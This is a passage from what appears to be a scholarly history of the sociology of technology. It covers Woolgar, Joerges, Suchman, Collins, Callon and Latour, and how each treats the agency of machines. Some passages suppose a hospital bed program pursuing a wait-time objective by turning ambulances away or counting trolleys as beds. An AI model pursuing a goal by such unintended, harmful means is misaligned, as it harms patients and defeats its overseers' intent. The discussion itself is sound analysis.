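Woolgar then spent eighteen months at a British company that made microcomputers, mainly for schools. He worked as an assistant on a project to build a new range, which the company sold as the Stratus 286. His report, "Configuring the User", appeared in *A Sociology of Monsters*, edited by Law (1991).

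Woolgar described the computer as a text that its makers write and its users read. He had "no wish to insist that machines actually are texts", and only wanted to see how far the comparison would go. It led him to look at how a text limits its readers. The sociologist Dorothy Smith had shown that someone can arrange an account of a person's behaviour so that readers find mental illness in it. Woolgar thought designers similarly arrange a computer so that users find a purpose in it, and come to see their own work as the sort of problem it solves. He called this configuring the user, which meant defining who the user is and limiting what that person is likely to do.

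Much of this happened long before anyone outside the company used the machine. Technical support staff told stories about users, including one about a school that left its computer in the box for up to four months because everyone was too scared of it. They said the engineers knew nothing about users. An engineer told Woolgar that users could only ask for new combinations of what already existed, so the company had to rely on its managing director's vision. When Woolgar offered to play a naive user, a colleague who didn't know he was a researcher rebuked him, because nobody inside the company could see things as users did.

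The computer's case marked the same boundary. Engineers left their machines open on the bench and jiggled the circuit boards when something went wrong. Customers got a sealed box, with labels warning that opening it risked electrocution and would void the warranty. A replacement disk drive came with a list of prohibitions and a telephone number to call in case of doubt. Woolgar acknowledged that no design can prevent unexpected uses, and some customers opened the box anyway. Staff treated them as offenders and passed on "atrocity stories" about them.

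In early 1989 the company tested the machine and its manuals on people. Secrecy ruled out using the public, so the subjects included two night-shift workers from the factory, a technical writer, the head of the department running the tests, and Woolgar. The tests were videotaped in the sitting room of a Victorian terraced house. The testers wanted subjects to behave naturally, but kept having to explain how. When one tester told a subject that of course a user would know the word-processing program Write, the subject answered, "I've used WRITE before so it would take me longer."

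During a test, a woman called Ruth was asked to connect a printer. She looked for the socket, compared the back of the machine with the instruction booklets, and finally said she must be "extremely thick". The tester, Nina, went to look. The task was impossible because the cable was for an older range of the company's computers, and Nina told Ruth that "we were being silly asking you to do it".

Woolgar drew a lot from this small mix-up. People tend to blame the user when a beginner has trouble with an established product, and the machine when an expert has trouble with a prototype. Here neither the user nor the machine had a settled reputation, so nobody could say whether Ruth or the computer was failing until Nina inspected the socket. Her finding determined, in retrospect, whether the session had been a test of Ruth or of the computer.

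The evidence is thin in some respects. Woolgar names only six subjects, all with some connection to the company, and nobody wrote up the results in final form. The testers also tended to rewind the videotape and record over parts they found embarrassing or dull, though Woolgar had a complete sound recording. These limits matter little to his main point, which needs only one clear case of people working out whom to blame, but they do mean that he learned more about how the company imagined its users than about the teachers who eventually bought the machine.

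### Joerges's objections

The Berlin sociologist Bernward Joerges had by then published two critiques of the new sociology of technology. He responded to Woolgar's 1985 article, along with work by Turkle, the French sociologist Michel Callon and the American sociologist Randall Collins, who expected that sociologists would finally make AI succeed.

In *Images of Technology in Sociology*, Joerges (1990) objected, as he did with Turkle, to sociologists building engineers' metaphors of machines as thinking creatures into their own theory. He did not object to their recording that engineers talk this way. He argued that science had gained much of its power by separating natural processes from myth, and that social scientists were now putting the myth back, a "reenchantment of disenchantment". He thought this also helped technological institutions to define what their products are.

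Joerges pressed this hardest against Woolgar's account of the salespeople. Woolgar had said that people in AI profit from a sharp line between humans and machines, but Joerges replied that they were the ones erasing it. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon, compared the coming change to the transition from nonlife to life, and one of his assistants said that they were all, in a sense, trying to play God. Philosophers, by contrast, mostly denied that machines could think. A sociologist who drops the distinction in order to resist AI's promoters may therefore end up repeating their claims.

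Joerges also suspected that such talk benefits managers, because staff who think of a computer as a person don't see which of their superiors' controls the software applies. He suggested investigating this but gave no example.

Joerges himself held that machines act but are not actors. People transfer patterns of action to a device, such as timekeeping to a clock or calculation to a computer, so that the patterns can run without them. The device does not become a subject by running them. Joerges recommended agnosticism about anything further, and wanted sociologists to study what machines do and what people do with them, as well as the stories people tell about them. He would treat computers as actors only once they could talk back in a way that deserved to be called existential, or even moral. He did not explain how to recognise such talk, and present-day chatbots produce existential remarks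 when asked.

### What Woolgar could answer

Woolgar's defence begins by distinguishing between studying a metaphor and believing it. If some AI promoters insist on the line and others erase it, a sociologist of attribution has more to study. The same vendor may call a program intelligent when selling it and a mere tool when something goes wrong. The sociologist can study both descriptions without deciding which is true. The fieldwork also meets part of Joerges's demand, since Woolgar watched people struggle with sockets and seals as well as listening to them talk about computers.

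Woolgar could also ask Joerges what justifies "machines act but are not actors", since that sentence also distinguishes machines from actors. "Configuring the User" ends with a version of this reply. Woolgar answered the complaint that machines have intentions only metaphorically by saying that all descriptions are metaphorical, and he seriously asked what entitles us to attribute intentions to people in the first place. But even if descriptions of people's and machines' intentions are both metaphors, they are not equally useful. Saying that Ruth thought the socket was at the back explains why she walked round the table. Woolgar's joke that the computer "must have known that the plug was not going to fit" adds nothing to the explanation that the shape of the plug already provides.

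Woolgar then stopped suspending judgment and took the machine's side, if only for fun. He raised the objection that machines may have no wish to talk in human terms, and left it unanswered. Joerges had complained in 1989 that sociologists wrote as if expert systems had begun publishing articles about the failings of engineers. Woolgar ended his essay with a letter from one computer to another, complaining about the "squidgies" on its keyboard. The essay also cites fieldwork among an African people by a certain Menteur. The name is French for "liar", and the fieldwork seems to be a spoof. The jokes are good, but they support Joerges's complaint that it is hard to tell what these sociologists are claiming.

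### Blame and objectives

Woolgar used the phrase "moral order of representation" for a society's shared picture of which things can do what, and of the rights and responsibilities that go with it. For example, a court considers the intentions of a robber who fires a gun, but not those of the gun. People who attribute crime to the criminal's character favour removing the criminal, while those who attribute it to upbringing favour counselling. Deciding what someone or something can do is therefore often a step towards deciding whom to blame.

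Woolgar's method is useful in the hospital. Suppose the bed program lets doctors approve a discharge with one keystroke but requires them to type a reason for keeping a patient. Its makers have, in Woolgar's term, configured the user as a doctor who normally agrees to discharge. If a patient comes back sicker, the record will contain the doctor's approval and no objection. An investigator using Woolgar's method would notice that the screen's design gave the hospital this excuse in advance.

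Woolgar would not say whether the excuse is a good one. This hardly mattered in the sitting room, because Nina had looked at the cable and admitted the mistake. A teacher alone in a school with the same cable might have gone on believing that she was stupid. Anyone who says that the company would then have wronged her has to treat the mismatched plug as a fact, not merely as the interpretation that the people in the room agreed on. Woolgar relies on that fact when he tells the story, but his method gives him no grounds for passing judgment, and Rob Kling attacked this gap in the early 1990s. Woolgar studied how people assign responsibility but declined to assign it himself, which makes him an exception to the usual summary that critics of this period all held designers responsible.

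Woolgar wrote nothing about dangerous objectives, though his scepticism about machine intelligence did not rule that out. A hospital can test whether its bed program has an objective without deciding whether the program is intelligent. In one way Woolgar makes this easier, because he removes the temptation to decide what the program is before looking at how it behaves. His proposal to treat machines as subjects even seems to require such tests, since sociologists learn a lot about people by seeing what they do when something gets in their way.

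Woolgar studied the Stratus, a desktop computer of 1989. When the plug didn't fit, it did nothing, because it had no goal that the plug could block. If "knowing" and "conspiring" apply to that machine, they apply to every machine, so they don't distinguish the program that looks for another way to shorten the wait. The testers in the terraced house recorded what their subjects tried after a first attempt failed, but those subjects were all people.

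## Suchman and Collins on whether machines act, 1987–2026

Woolgar commented on early drafts of a doctoral thesis by Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center in California. Like Woolgar, she studied beginners struggling with an unfamiliar machine. Woolgar avoided saying what people and machines really do, but Suchman thought a theory of human action could be right or wrong, and that the one most AI researchers used was wrong. They assumed that to act is to carry out a plan. Suchman (1985) argued against this in *Plans and Situated Actions*, a Xerox report that became a book in 1987. In *On rereading*, Duguid (2013) calls the book a landmark among principled challenges to "strong" AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind.

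### Goal, search, execution

In the planning model, an agent has a goal, searches for steps that lead to it, and then carries them out. Suchman's main example was Shakey, a robot the Stanford Research Institute began building in the mid-1960s to find its way through several rooms and move objects between them. Its planning program, STRIPS, worked from ends to means, as the General Problem Solver had. It described every action by its preconditions, which must be true beforehand, and its effects, which will be true afterwards.

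Suppose the goal is to have a box in the next room. STRIPS searches for an action with that effect, such as pushing the box through the doorway. The robot must be beside the box to push it, so getting there becomes a subgoal. The program continues backwards until it reaches an action whose preconditions already hold, and the plan is the resulting chain of actions in forward order.

A second program, PLANEX, monitored the plan's execution. It assumed that each step had worked and added a small margin of error to its record of the robot's position. When the accumulated error grew large enough, a camera checked where Shakey actually was, but most of the time PLANEX relied on the position the plan predicted.

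Psychologists applied the same model to people. In 1960 George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram proposed that a plan is to an organism what a program is to a computer. On this view, understanding someone means working out her plan from what she does. The AI researcher James Allen pointed out that this is hard even when she is only turning on a light. People usually flip a switch, but in a basement they may tighten the bulb, and in an old house they may hit the wall. Allen therefore defined the action by its result, a change in the light from off to on.

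### Four copies of page one

Xerox had heard complaints that one of its large photocopiers was "too complicated". Suchman spent about twenty hours watching new users in offices and was as confused as they were. Xerox researchers then attached an "expert help system" to the copier, a program that selected a plan from users' answers to questions about the job and displayed instructions one screen at a time. Like STRIPS, it worked backwards from the last step of the procedure until it found a requirement that was not yet met, then showed the instruction for meeting it. If someone repeated a job with the cover already closed, the program skipped the instruction to close it.

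Suchman videotaped first-time users of the system, often in pairs, because two people working together tell each other what they think is going on. She transcribed the tapes in four columns. The first recorded the users' actions that the machine could not detect, and the second recorded those it could. The third recorded what the machine displayed, and the fourth gave the designer's reason for displaying it.

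In one recording, two people want four copies of a three-page document. The screen shows that the copier's document handler takes all the pages at once. Earlier copiers took one page at a time, and the users load only page one.

| What the users did | What the machine detected | What the design assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Put page one in the handler | A document in the handler | The whole document is loaded and ready to print |
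| Pressed "Start" and got four copies | The selection, and the end of printing | The job is finished and the originals can come out |
| Took out page one | An empty handler | Only the copies remain to be collected |
| Put in page two | A document in the handler | Someone still has to remove the originals |

After the copies came out, the first user asked, "So it made four of the first?" Anyone who knew the copier would have recognised the mistake from that question, but the machine could not detect speech. The screen showed that the copies had been made, which was true of page one and seemed to confirm that she was doing the right thing. When the instruction to remove the original appeared, she replied that she had, and had put in the second. She expected the machine to copy page two, but the program would not continue until someone emptied the handler.

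Suchman called this kind of trouble a garden path. She accepted that the designers could have added a check for the number of pages, but thought this would not solve the general problem. An observer learned what the users intended mainly from their talk, and the machine detected only a few of the effects of their actions.

The opposite also happened when another pair wanted five copies of a bound document. The copier first had to make a single loose copy to work from. When that one copy came out, they concluded that something had gone wrong and stopped, although everything was in order. A third pair, stuck on an instruction they had already followed, opened and closed part of the copier in the hope that "it'll think we're done". They moved the wrong part, but the trick would have worked with the right one. These users had a rough model of the program and tried to get around it, as the bed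 program might do with doctors.

### What plans are for

Suchman compared a plan to a map. *Planmessighet og hverdagsliv* (Svein, 2023) quotes a passage from the 1987 book in which she wrote that "it is wrong to imagine plans as controlling actions", just as it would be absurd to say that a map controls a traveller. A map can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller can see it. Similarly, an instruction to load "all of your originals" relies on the reader to know how many there are. People also use plans afterwards to explain what they did, usually leaving out the improvising. Suchman concluded that plans are resources for action and do not determine it.

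Suchman argued in *Talk with Machines, Redux* (2021) that even when everything goes according to plan, someone has to fit the plan to the circumstances, and the plan can never fully specify how. She was rejecting the view, which many readers had attributed to her, that people follow their plans until something goes wrong and then improvise. She had earlier made a similar point with an exercise by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who asked students to write down what two people had understood in a short conversation. The more precision he demanded, the more there was to explain, and eventually the students gave up.

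Suchman's argument is strong against treating a plan as the mechanism that produces behaviour, but much weaker against machine goals, as an example from her preface shows. A European navigator, she wrote, charts a course and tries to stay on it. A navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, starts with an objective and responds to wind, waves and stars as they change. He can point towards his destination at any moment but can't describe his course. Suchman held that all action is essentially like the Trukese navigator's. But he has an objective, so an agent can lack a plan and still pursue a goal.

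Philip Agre and David Chapman at MIT soon built a program along these lines. Their Pengi (1987) played a video game in which a penguin fights bees by kicking blocks of ice at them. Pengi reacted to whatever was near the penguin, without making a plan.

Suchman was sceptical about goals too. She pointed out that people often recognise something as their goal only after they have reached it, and that explaining an action by its goal may only restate that the action was purposeful. This is a fair criticism of using goals to explain actions, but goals can still help us predict what a program will do when someone blocks its usual method.

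By this test, the copier's help system barely had an objective. It showed a kind of persistence when it returned to an earlier instruction after a user undid a step. But when the user with page two did not follow the instruction on the screen, the system had no other way to complete the job and kept displaying the same screen.

Suchman said she did not mean to criticise this design, but her analysis makes it harder to blame the user for ignoring the instructions. Designers work from an imagined sequence of events, and the user has to cope when the actual sequence differs.

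### What communities know

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Bath, approached AI by asking where people get their knowledge. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he had studied physicists trying to build a new kind of laser, and found that nobody succeeded from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built one, and had picked up tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to put all of it into words.

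In *Artificial experts*, Collins (1990) argued that machines are limited because nobody can reproduce in symbols what every community knows. An expert system's rules contained only what a specialist could put into words. A newcomer to a laboratory also learns when to break a rule, by spending time with people who already know. Collins called this socialisation and thought that machines did not undergo it.

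Collins disagreed with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had argued that computers would need bodies to be intelligent. In slides he prepared in 2016 at the Cardiff School of Social Sciences, Collins cited Madeleine, a disabled woman who had never fed herself but spoke eloquently and was highly literate. He argued that if she could join a society mainly through language, a computer would need very little body, provided it could be socialised.

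Collins also had to explain why unsocialised machines seem to do so much. According to the publisher's description of his book, a machine can mimic people if they "help it out, or overlook its mistakes", which Collins argues they constantly do. For example, 1 ÷ 3 × 3 on a cheap calculator gives 0.9999999. The user writes down 1 and, if asked, would probably say that the calculator had worked it out.

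Suchman describes an experiment by Garfinkel in which students put yes-or-no questions about their personal problems to a counsellor in another room, who answered at random. One student asked whether to come to school every night after supper to study. The answer was no, and the student reported that the counsellor had advised against it. When two answers conflicted, students decided that the counsellor had learned more in between or had some deeper purpose. Suchman thought this readiness to find meaning in the answers helped to explain ELIZA's success.

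Repair of this kind makes responsibility harder to assign. Suppose a program draws up a hospital's morning discharge list. A nurse crosses off one patient because he died in the night, and another because she has nobody at home to look after her. At the end of the year the hospital reports that the program works well. If it then cuts the nurse's job to save money, the program becomes dangerous even though its code hasn't changed. Whoever cut the job ought to answer for that, but may not have known that the nurse was correcting the list.

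Collins and Steven Yearley also defended the distinction between people and things against Bruno Latour and Michel Callon, who wanted to describe both in the same vocabulary.

### Wolfe's argument about ambiguity

In 1991, Alan Wolfe made a more philosophical argument that machines cannot act in ambiguous situations. According to Yolgörmez (2019), in *Machines That Collaborate, Disrupt and Make Change Challenge Our Notion of Human-Centered*, Wolfe asked whether a machine made of parts "as dumb as possible" could act as real people do. He borrowed a distinction from George Herbert Mead, whom Suchman also used, between the brain, which processes, and the mind, which makes meaning. He thought machines had only the equivalent of a brain.

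Yolgörmez objects that Wolfe defines "social" and "human" in terms of each other, which excludes machines whatever they do. The objection is right about Wolfe's definition, but Wolfe also made a testable prediction that machines will fail to handle ambiguity.

Computer scientists later devised such a test, using pairs of sentences called Winograd schemas. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the word "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Grammar doesn't determine which is meant, so a reader has to know something about trophies and suitcases. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) recalls a contest in New York in which the programs performed "abjectly". But in *WinoGrande* (2019), Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reported that a language model trained on many similar sentences got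 90 per cent of the original set right.

Some ambiguities matter more than those about suitcases. In a patient's notes, "comfortable" may mean that he is recovering or that he is dying, and a program that used the notes to draw up discharge lists would have to tell which. The schemas show that Wolfe was wrong to treat ambiguity as something machines could not resolve, but not that a given program will read a given note correctly.

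### The critique becomes less secure

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person or machine and tries to tell which it is. Collins wrote in his 2016 slides that no computer could pass a demanding Turing test, or would in the foreseeable future, because nobody knew how to build a machine that could be socialised. But he added that the sociological critique, which had worked well for a couple of decades, might be "becoming less secure".

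The doubt came from search engines and deep learning, the training of large neural networks on many examples. Rules typed into an expert system in 1985 would go out of date as the language changed, but a program that continually read what people wrote might keep up. Collins replied that reading everything is different from knowing whom to trust. Google ranked pages by popularity, so a popular website opposing vaccines would count as a good source. *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) reviews a book in which Collins still denied that deep learning had brought computers close to human thought.

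The prediction failed within ten years. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a program, and then say which was the person. The judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, 73 per cent of the time, more often than they chose the real people. They chose Meta's LLaMa-3.1, given the same instructions, 56 per cent of the time, ELIZA 23 per cent, and GPT-4o, without a persona, 21 per cent.

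Collins had specified a "demanding" test, and five minutes with a stranger is not very demanding, though Turing suggested that length. Collins's own version, the Imitation Game, is much harder to pass. In it, people from one social group pretend to belong to another while a judge tries to identify them. The scores of ELIZA and GPT-4o also suggest that a convincing manner counted for a lot, since GPT-4o could discuss far more subjects than ELIZA. Even so, a sociologist in 2016 would hardly have expected judges to choose the machine over the person.

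Suchman's assessment has also held up poorly. In 2021 she wrote that there had been "notably little progress" towards systems capable of social interaction, and that her book's argument still held. A current chatbot, told that the copier has made four copies of page one, can ask how many pages there are and explain what went wrong. It can detect and repair at least some misunderstandings, which the help system could not do at all. Her point about access holds up better, because somebody still has to tell the chatbot what the copier has done. Likewise, the bed program cannot take a patient's empty flat into account if nobody has recorded it.

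By 2024 Collins had changed his argument. He accepted that language models were embedding themselves in human language in a much more human-like way than expert systems had. He now thought they lacked primary socialisation, in which small children learn a moral code from their families, including the difference between truth and lies. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books as his. One had a mistake in the title and a wrong date, one did not seem to exist, and two were altered versions of other people's titles.

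Companies try to correct such behaviour by training the model further to follow accepted moral standards. Collins called this retrospective socialisation and urged people to watch who was doing it. He also feared that the models might socialise their users. So he still held people responsible, but in this account they are the ones who shape a model's conduct after it has learned from everybody else's writing.

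A follow-up article, *More problems of large language models*, sorts the models' failures into thirteen kinds. Six of these are simple technical mistakes, which fits poorly with Collins's 2016 statement that a lack of socialisation explains all the failings of computers.

In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) use a variation on the Monty Hall problem to examine where the models' successes come from. In the usual version, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant does better by switching to the third. ChatGPT got Colin Fraser's variation, the "Dumb Monty Hall problem", wrong in 2023, but language models were getting it right a year or so later. Collins and Thorne credit the improvement to people, who had by then written about the variation or corrected the models by hand, rather than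 to better reasoning.

Collins and Thorne then invented a new variation and gave it to a panel of people and a panel of models. The answers were starkly different, but they expect the models to catch up soon, again because people will write about it. Their explanation is hard to test because they can take failure as evidence that the models don't understand and attribute success to what people have written. They could test it by keeping a puzzle out of print and trying it on later models. The explanation also works much better for well-known puzzles than for new mathematics, since AI systems have proved theorems whose proofs no human had written.

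Collins and Thorne are more persuasive about knowledge that people share mainly by talking. Collins once sent gravitational-wave physicists a professionally written paper that attacked their detection method. The physicists decided not to pursue it, partly because they had never heard of the author or the journal, and because its style and hostility to relativity marked it as a crank's work. A model trained only on the published literature might treat such a paper as credible. But this problem comes from the model's limited access to information, and it would shrink if scientists gave a model access to their meetings.

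### Understanding and pursuing outcomes

Machines could lack human understanding and still pursue outcomes, as chess shows. Dreyfus argued that grandmasters take in the whole board in a way no program could, and predicted that no computer would beat one. He may have been right about how grandmasters play, but computers beat them by searching further ahead. Collins himself makes this point, and adds that deep-learning programs can now become unbeatable at such games in a day or two by playing millions of games against themselves.

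Collins and Thorne also see no reason why such machines should not do useful research in sciences where everyone agrees on methods and assumptions. They think machines are weaker where the right action depends on social context, as with a greeting. This claim is about which outcomes machines can reliably reach. It allows that they can reach some, which is all that was needed by the AI researchers who defined an agent by a measure of its performance.

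These arguments strengthen Wiener's worry about putting the wrong purpose into a machine. Suchman explained why instructions are always incomplete, and Collins explained why so much of what people know never gets written down. A human bed manager told to shorten waits knows without being told that she must not turn ambulances away. If the hospital gives the same instruction to a program that searches for ways to shorten waits, somebody has to think of adding a rule against turning ambulances away to the objective, then another against counting trolleys as beds, and so on through a list that, by Collins's argument, nobody could complete.

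A language model might supply much of what is missing, since it was trained on a great deal of text about hospitals and could probably say that turning ambulances away is wrong. It might still turn them away when the average wait was rising, depending on what its training has led it to bring about. A typed conversation about ambulances is a poor way to find out whether it would.

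## Actor-network theory and the agency of things, 1986–1995

Collins distinguished sharply between people, who pick up knowledge by living together, and machines, which don't. Michel Callon and Bruno Latour, at the School of Mines, an engineering school in Paris, were writing studies that did not use this distinction. With the British sociologist John Law and a few others, they developed an approach soon called actor-network theory. An actor-network study traces everything that made a difference to an event, whether a person, a shellfish or a spring, and how these things came to depend on one another.

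The main rule of the approach is generalised symmetry, which requires an author to describe humans and nonhumans in the same vocabulary. Because "actor" suggests a person, Callon and Latour borrowed the word "actant" from A. J. Greimas, a theorist of narrative who held that a magic ring could play a part in a story just as a prince could. They used it for anything, human or not, that makes a difference to a course of action.

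### Scallops that would not anchor

Callon (1986), in *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, accused sociologists of science of inconsistency. They treated every claim about nature as open to dispute, but explained why one claim had won by pointing to classes, professions or interests, as though everyone agreed about those. They already explained true and false beliefs alike, and Callon wanted them also to treat society as being as uncertain as nature and to use one set of terms for both. Any number of vocabularies would do, he wrote, provided the author doesn't switch between them when moving from technical matters to social ones.

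His case was a plan to farm scallops in St Brieuc Bay in Brittany. Scallops fetched high prices, especially at Christmas. At nearby Brest, starfish, hard winters and year-round dredging had almost wiped them out. The stock at St Brieuc was falling more slowly, partly because the boats stayed in harbour for half the year. Customers preferred scallops with their coral, the orange roe, which those at St Brieuc lose in spring and summer.

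In 1972 three researchers from a public oceanographic body described to a conference at Brest the scallop farming they had seen in Japan. Growers there hung collectors in the sea, and scallop larvae anchored themselves to the collectors and grew out of reach of predators. The growers then sowed the young scallops on the seabed and harvested them two or three years later. But the Japanese scallop was a different species, and nobody knew whether the French one, *Pecten maximus*, could be farmed the same way.

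The researchers then redefined what the other parties were and wanted, which let them speak for those parties. Callon calls this translation. On their account, the fishermen wanted to protect their future income, other biologists wanted knowledge, and the scallops "wanted" to survive, so all of them needed to know whether *Pecten maximus* anchors. Callon calls this question an obligatory passage point because every party had to go through it, and therefore through the three researchers, to get what it wanted.

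The researchers then had to keep each party in the role they had assigned it. They used lines of fine-netted bags to shield the larvae from starfish, currents and dredges, and they held meetings and presented graphs of the falling stock to the fishermen's representatives. Callon describes the experiments as long negotiations with the larvae. More larvae anchored where the tide was weak and within five metres of the sea floor, and they grew slowly on straw or broom, which let too little water through. Other scientists accepted the results on condition that the researchers acknowledged earlier work, and the fishermen's representatives agreed to everything without discussion.

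In November 1974 the researchers spoke at Brest for all the scallops in the bay, based on about a hundred larvae. Callon compares this to an election. A few larvae anchor and someone counts them, much as a few fishermen vote and someone counts the slips. In both cases someone then speaks for a large, silent group and may turn out not to represent it.

In the following years the collectors stayed empty. The young scallops from the first experiment were growing in a reserve behind a concrete belt until a crowd of fishermen took them one Christmas Eve.

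Callon calls both events dissidence, and writes that the larvae "refuse" to enter the collectors. In a footnote he warns against reading this as anthropomorphism. The reasons for what scallops do may lie "in their genes, in divinely ordained schemes or anything else", and for his purposes it doesn't matter which. In another footnote he denies crediting the currents with motives. So an actant in this study only has to be something the project depends on, whether or not it has aims.

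The shared vocabulary is useful here because an account that mentioned only people could not explain why the plan failed. But "dissidence" covers two different problems. The fishermen wanted the scallops, so if the researchers had posted a guard on the reserve, the fishermen could have come at night or bribed him. A larva that misses one net doesn't look for another. The starfish are somewhere in between. The researchers evidently knew this, since Callon reports that they responded to the two failures by changing the collectors for the larvae and starting a large campaign to educate the fishermen.

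### A door in Paris

Latour took the same approach to machines. *Mixing Humans with Non-Humans* (1988), which he published under the pseudonym Jim Johnson, describes an automatic door-closer. *Where are the missing masses?* (1992) expands this account. Its title comes from cosmology, where physicists cannot find enough mass in the universe to make their calculations balance. Latour thought sociologists had a similar difficulty, because social ties and moral rules seem too weak to explain why people behave as well as they do. He suggested looking to things for the rest of the explanation.

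One freezing February day, somebody stuck a note on the door of a building in La Villette where historians of science worked. It read, "The groom is on strike, for God's sake, keep the door closed." "Groom" is a French trade name for a door-closer.

Latour first imagines a wall without a door. Anyone who wanted to come in would have to knock a hole in it and brick it up again. With a hinged door, they only have to push. He calls this delegation, handing a task once done by people to a device. He advises judging how much work a device does by imagining what people would have to do without it.

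But hinges don't make people close the door behind them. The historians could train every visitor, which is hopeless, or hire a porter, who may fall asleep. They could fit a strong spring, but then the door slams, so regular users learn to keep their distance and strangers get a bloody nose. Latour, following his colleague Madeleine Akrich, uses the term "prescription" for what a device requires of its users. A hydraulic piston is gentler, because it stores some of the energy of each person who pushes the door and releases it slowly. But his young nephews and his grandmother couldn't open such a door by themselves, and anyone carrying parcels had trouble. Latour mentions Winner here. Like a flight of steps that stops a wheelchair, the door excludes some people whether or not anyone meant it to.

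Latour writes that devices take over the selective attitudes of the people who engineered them, which would suggest that the engineers are responsible for what the devices do. Elsewhere in the essay he spreads responsibility more widely. He recalls trying to drive without a seat belt and giving in to the car's alarm after twenty seconds. He concludes that he, the car, its engineers and the police together made him behave morally. He doesn't ask how to divide the blame if the belt had jammed. Critics soon made a general criticism of omissions like this one.

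Latour called the note an exact description, though most sociologists would say that its writer had projected a human trait onto a machine. He argued that the closer was already human-shaped, since people made it, it did a porter's job, and it shaped the conduct of everyone who came through. Yet he explains in a footnote that the piston was working and the spring was not. The note was right about the effect, a cold corridor, but it would have misled anyone who had to repair the door. A striking porter, unlike the closer, can be offered more money. In another footnote, Latour reports that students at a French management school went on strike for five days to get a door-closer for their cafeteria. They would presumably have gone back to class if the school had met their demand some other way, with a porter or a revolving door.

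Latour is more convincing about appearances. The old hospital at Beaune has a sixteenth-century meat roaster with a little figure, le Petit Bertrand, that turns a handle and moves its head from side to side with apparent pride. A heavy stone on a cord actually turns the spit, and the mechanism would work the same without the figure. Latour concludes that giving a machine a face is a choice of style. It follows that whether a machine has a face is not evidence about what it does.

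### From a red flag to a speed bump

Latour calls the instructions that an analyst could write out in place of a device its programme of action, and whatever works against them an antiprogramme. The programme at roadworks is "slow down", and the antiprogramme is drivers in a hurry. Latour slowed on a French motorway for what looked like a man in a yellow suit waving a red flag, but saw as he passed that it was a machine. He then discussed the other devices that engineers might have used, the simplest of which is the speed bump, which the French call a *gendarme couché*, a policeman lying down.

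| What is in the road | What makes the driver slow down | Who is trying to protect the workers |
|---|---|---|
| A sign announcing the works | Respect for the request | The road authority, and any driver who cares |
| A man with a flag | His signals, and the sight of someone in danger | The authority and the man, who can also shout |
| A machine dressed as the man | What looks like a man | The authority |
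| A speed bump | The prospect of a broken suspension | The authority |

Replacing the sign with a speed bump turns a moral request into a physical shock. It also changes the driver's aim, since he now slows down to protect his car, whether or not he cares about the workers or the law. Latour describes the same kind of change in the seat belt, where engineers give up on "don't drive too fast" and settle for the more selfish "if you do, at least don't kill yourself". Devices that rely on belief need a different kind of upkeep. Latour quotes a newspaper report that cardboard policemen had cut speeding in Denmark by a third, and that the police planned to replace them with real officers from time to time.

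The speed bump itself isn't trying to protect anybody. It jolts an ambulance as hard as a sports car, though the policeman it replaced would have waved the ambulance through. If drivers learn to steer round it on the verge, the bump stays as it is until the road authority puts in a post. Latour gives a real example from Paris, where drivers ignored the painted lines that forbade parking, and then the kerb. The city put heavy blocks along the pavement, close enough together to keep cars out, and he guessed that only a two-metre wall would finally work. The city tried another method each time the last one failed, which is good evidence that the city had an objective. The same applies to the hospital whose programmers keep patching until the wait comes down.

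Latour also imagined improving the mechanical flagman. Engineers could give it electronic eyes, make it wave faster when cars did not obey, or put a mask of Margaret Thatcher on it. He treats all of these as ways of making the device more like a person, but the mask changes only how it looks, while waving faster when cars fail to slow down adjusts its behavior to the result. This would be a very limited objective, since a flagman already waving as fast as it can could do nothing more. If it could also lower a barrier or raise a bump, and could search for the combination that slowed the most cars, it would have taken over some of the work that the city did in Paris. Wiener would have been interested in this change, but Latour's scale, which runs from words to things and from lifelike devices to plain ones, doesn't capture it because it could happen anywhere along the scale.

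### The quarrel with Bath

Pickering's 1992 collection *Science as Practice and Culture* included both an attack on the scallop and door-closer studies and the reply to it. Collins and Yearley (1992) named their attack *Epistemological chicken*, after the game in which whoever flinches first loses. They thought that their colleagues had been competing to hold the most radical position, and that the French had gone too far and ended up with a quite old-fashioned one.

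Collins and Yearley argue that the sociologist faces a dilemma. When she writes that the larvae did something, she may be reporting what scientists said about them. That report is a human product, and she can study how scientists came to agree on it. Or she may be saying what the larvae really did, but then she has to take the biologists' word for it, because they have the boats, the nets and the training. Giving agency to things thus returns to scientists and engineers the authority that sociologists of science had worked for years to examine from outside. Lezaun (2017), in *Actor-Network Theory*, quotes Collins and Yearley's verdict that the outcome is "a prosaic view of science and technology". He adds that the nonhuman agency in such studies is usually whatever the winners of the controversy said it was.

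Callon's text partly supports them. He accepts the researchers' report of what they saw in Japan because nobody contradicted it, and he relies on them for the fact that the later collectors were empty. But when they blame currents and predators for the failure, he presents this as their interpretation and doesn't endorse it. He was also asking how three people came to speak for a bay, and to answer that he needed to know what they counted and whom they convinced, but not why larvae settle.

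The dilemma is more serious for machines. A sociologist who wants to say what the hospital's bed program does can ask the vendor, but Woolgar had already described how people who sell expert systems present themselves as the only ones competent to speak for them. She can avoid the dilemma by getting the hospital to forbid early discharge for a month and watching what the program lists instead, though this suits neither side very well. It takes patience and a cooperative manager but hardly any computer science, and she doesn't have to accept anyone's account of how the program works.

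Others objected to giving things agency at all. Lezaun describes the historian Simon Schaffer's review of Latour's book on Louis Pasteur, which presents microbes as Pasteur's allies. Schaffer accused Latour of hylozoism, the belief that all matter is alive. He thought that by saying so little about Pasteur's experiments, the book restored the image of Pasteur as a miracle-worker that it had set out to dismantle.

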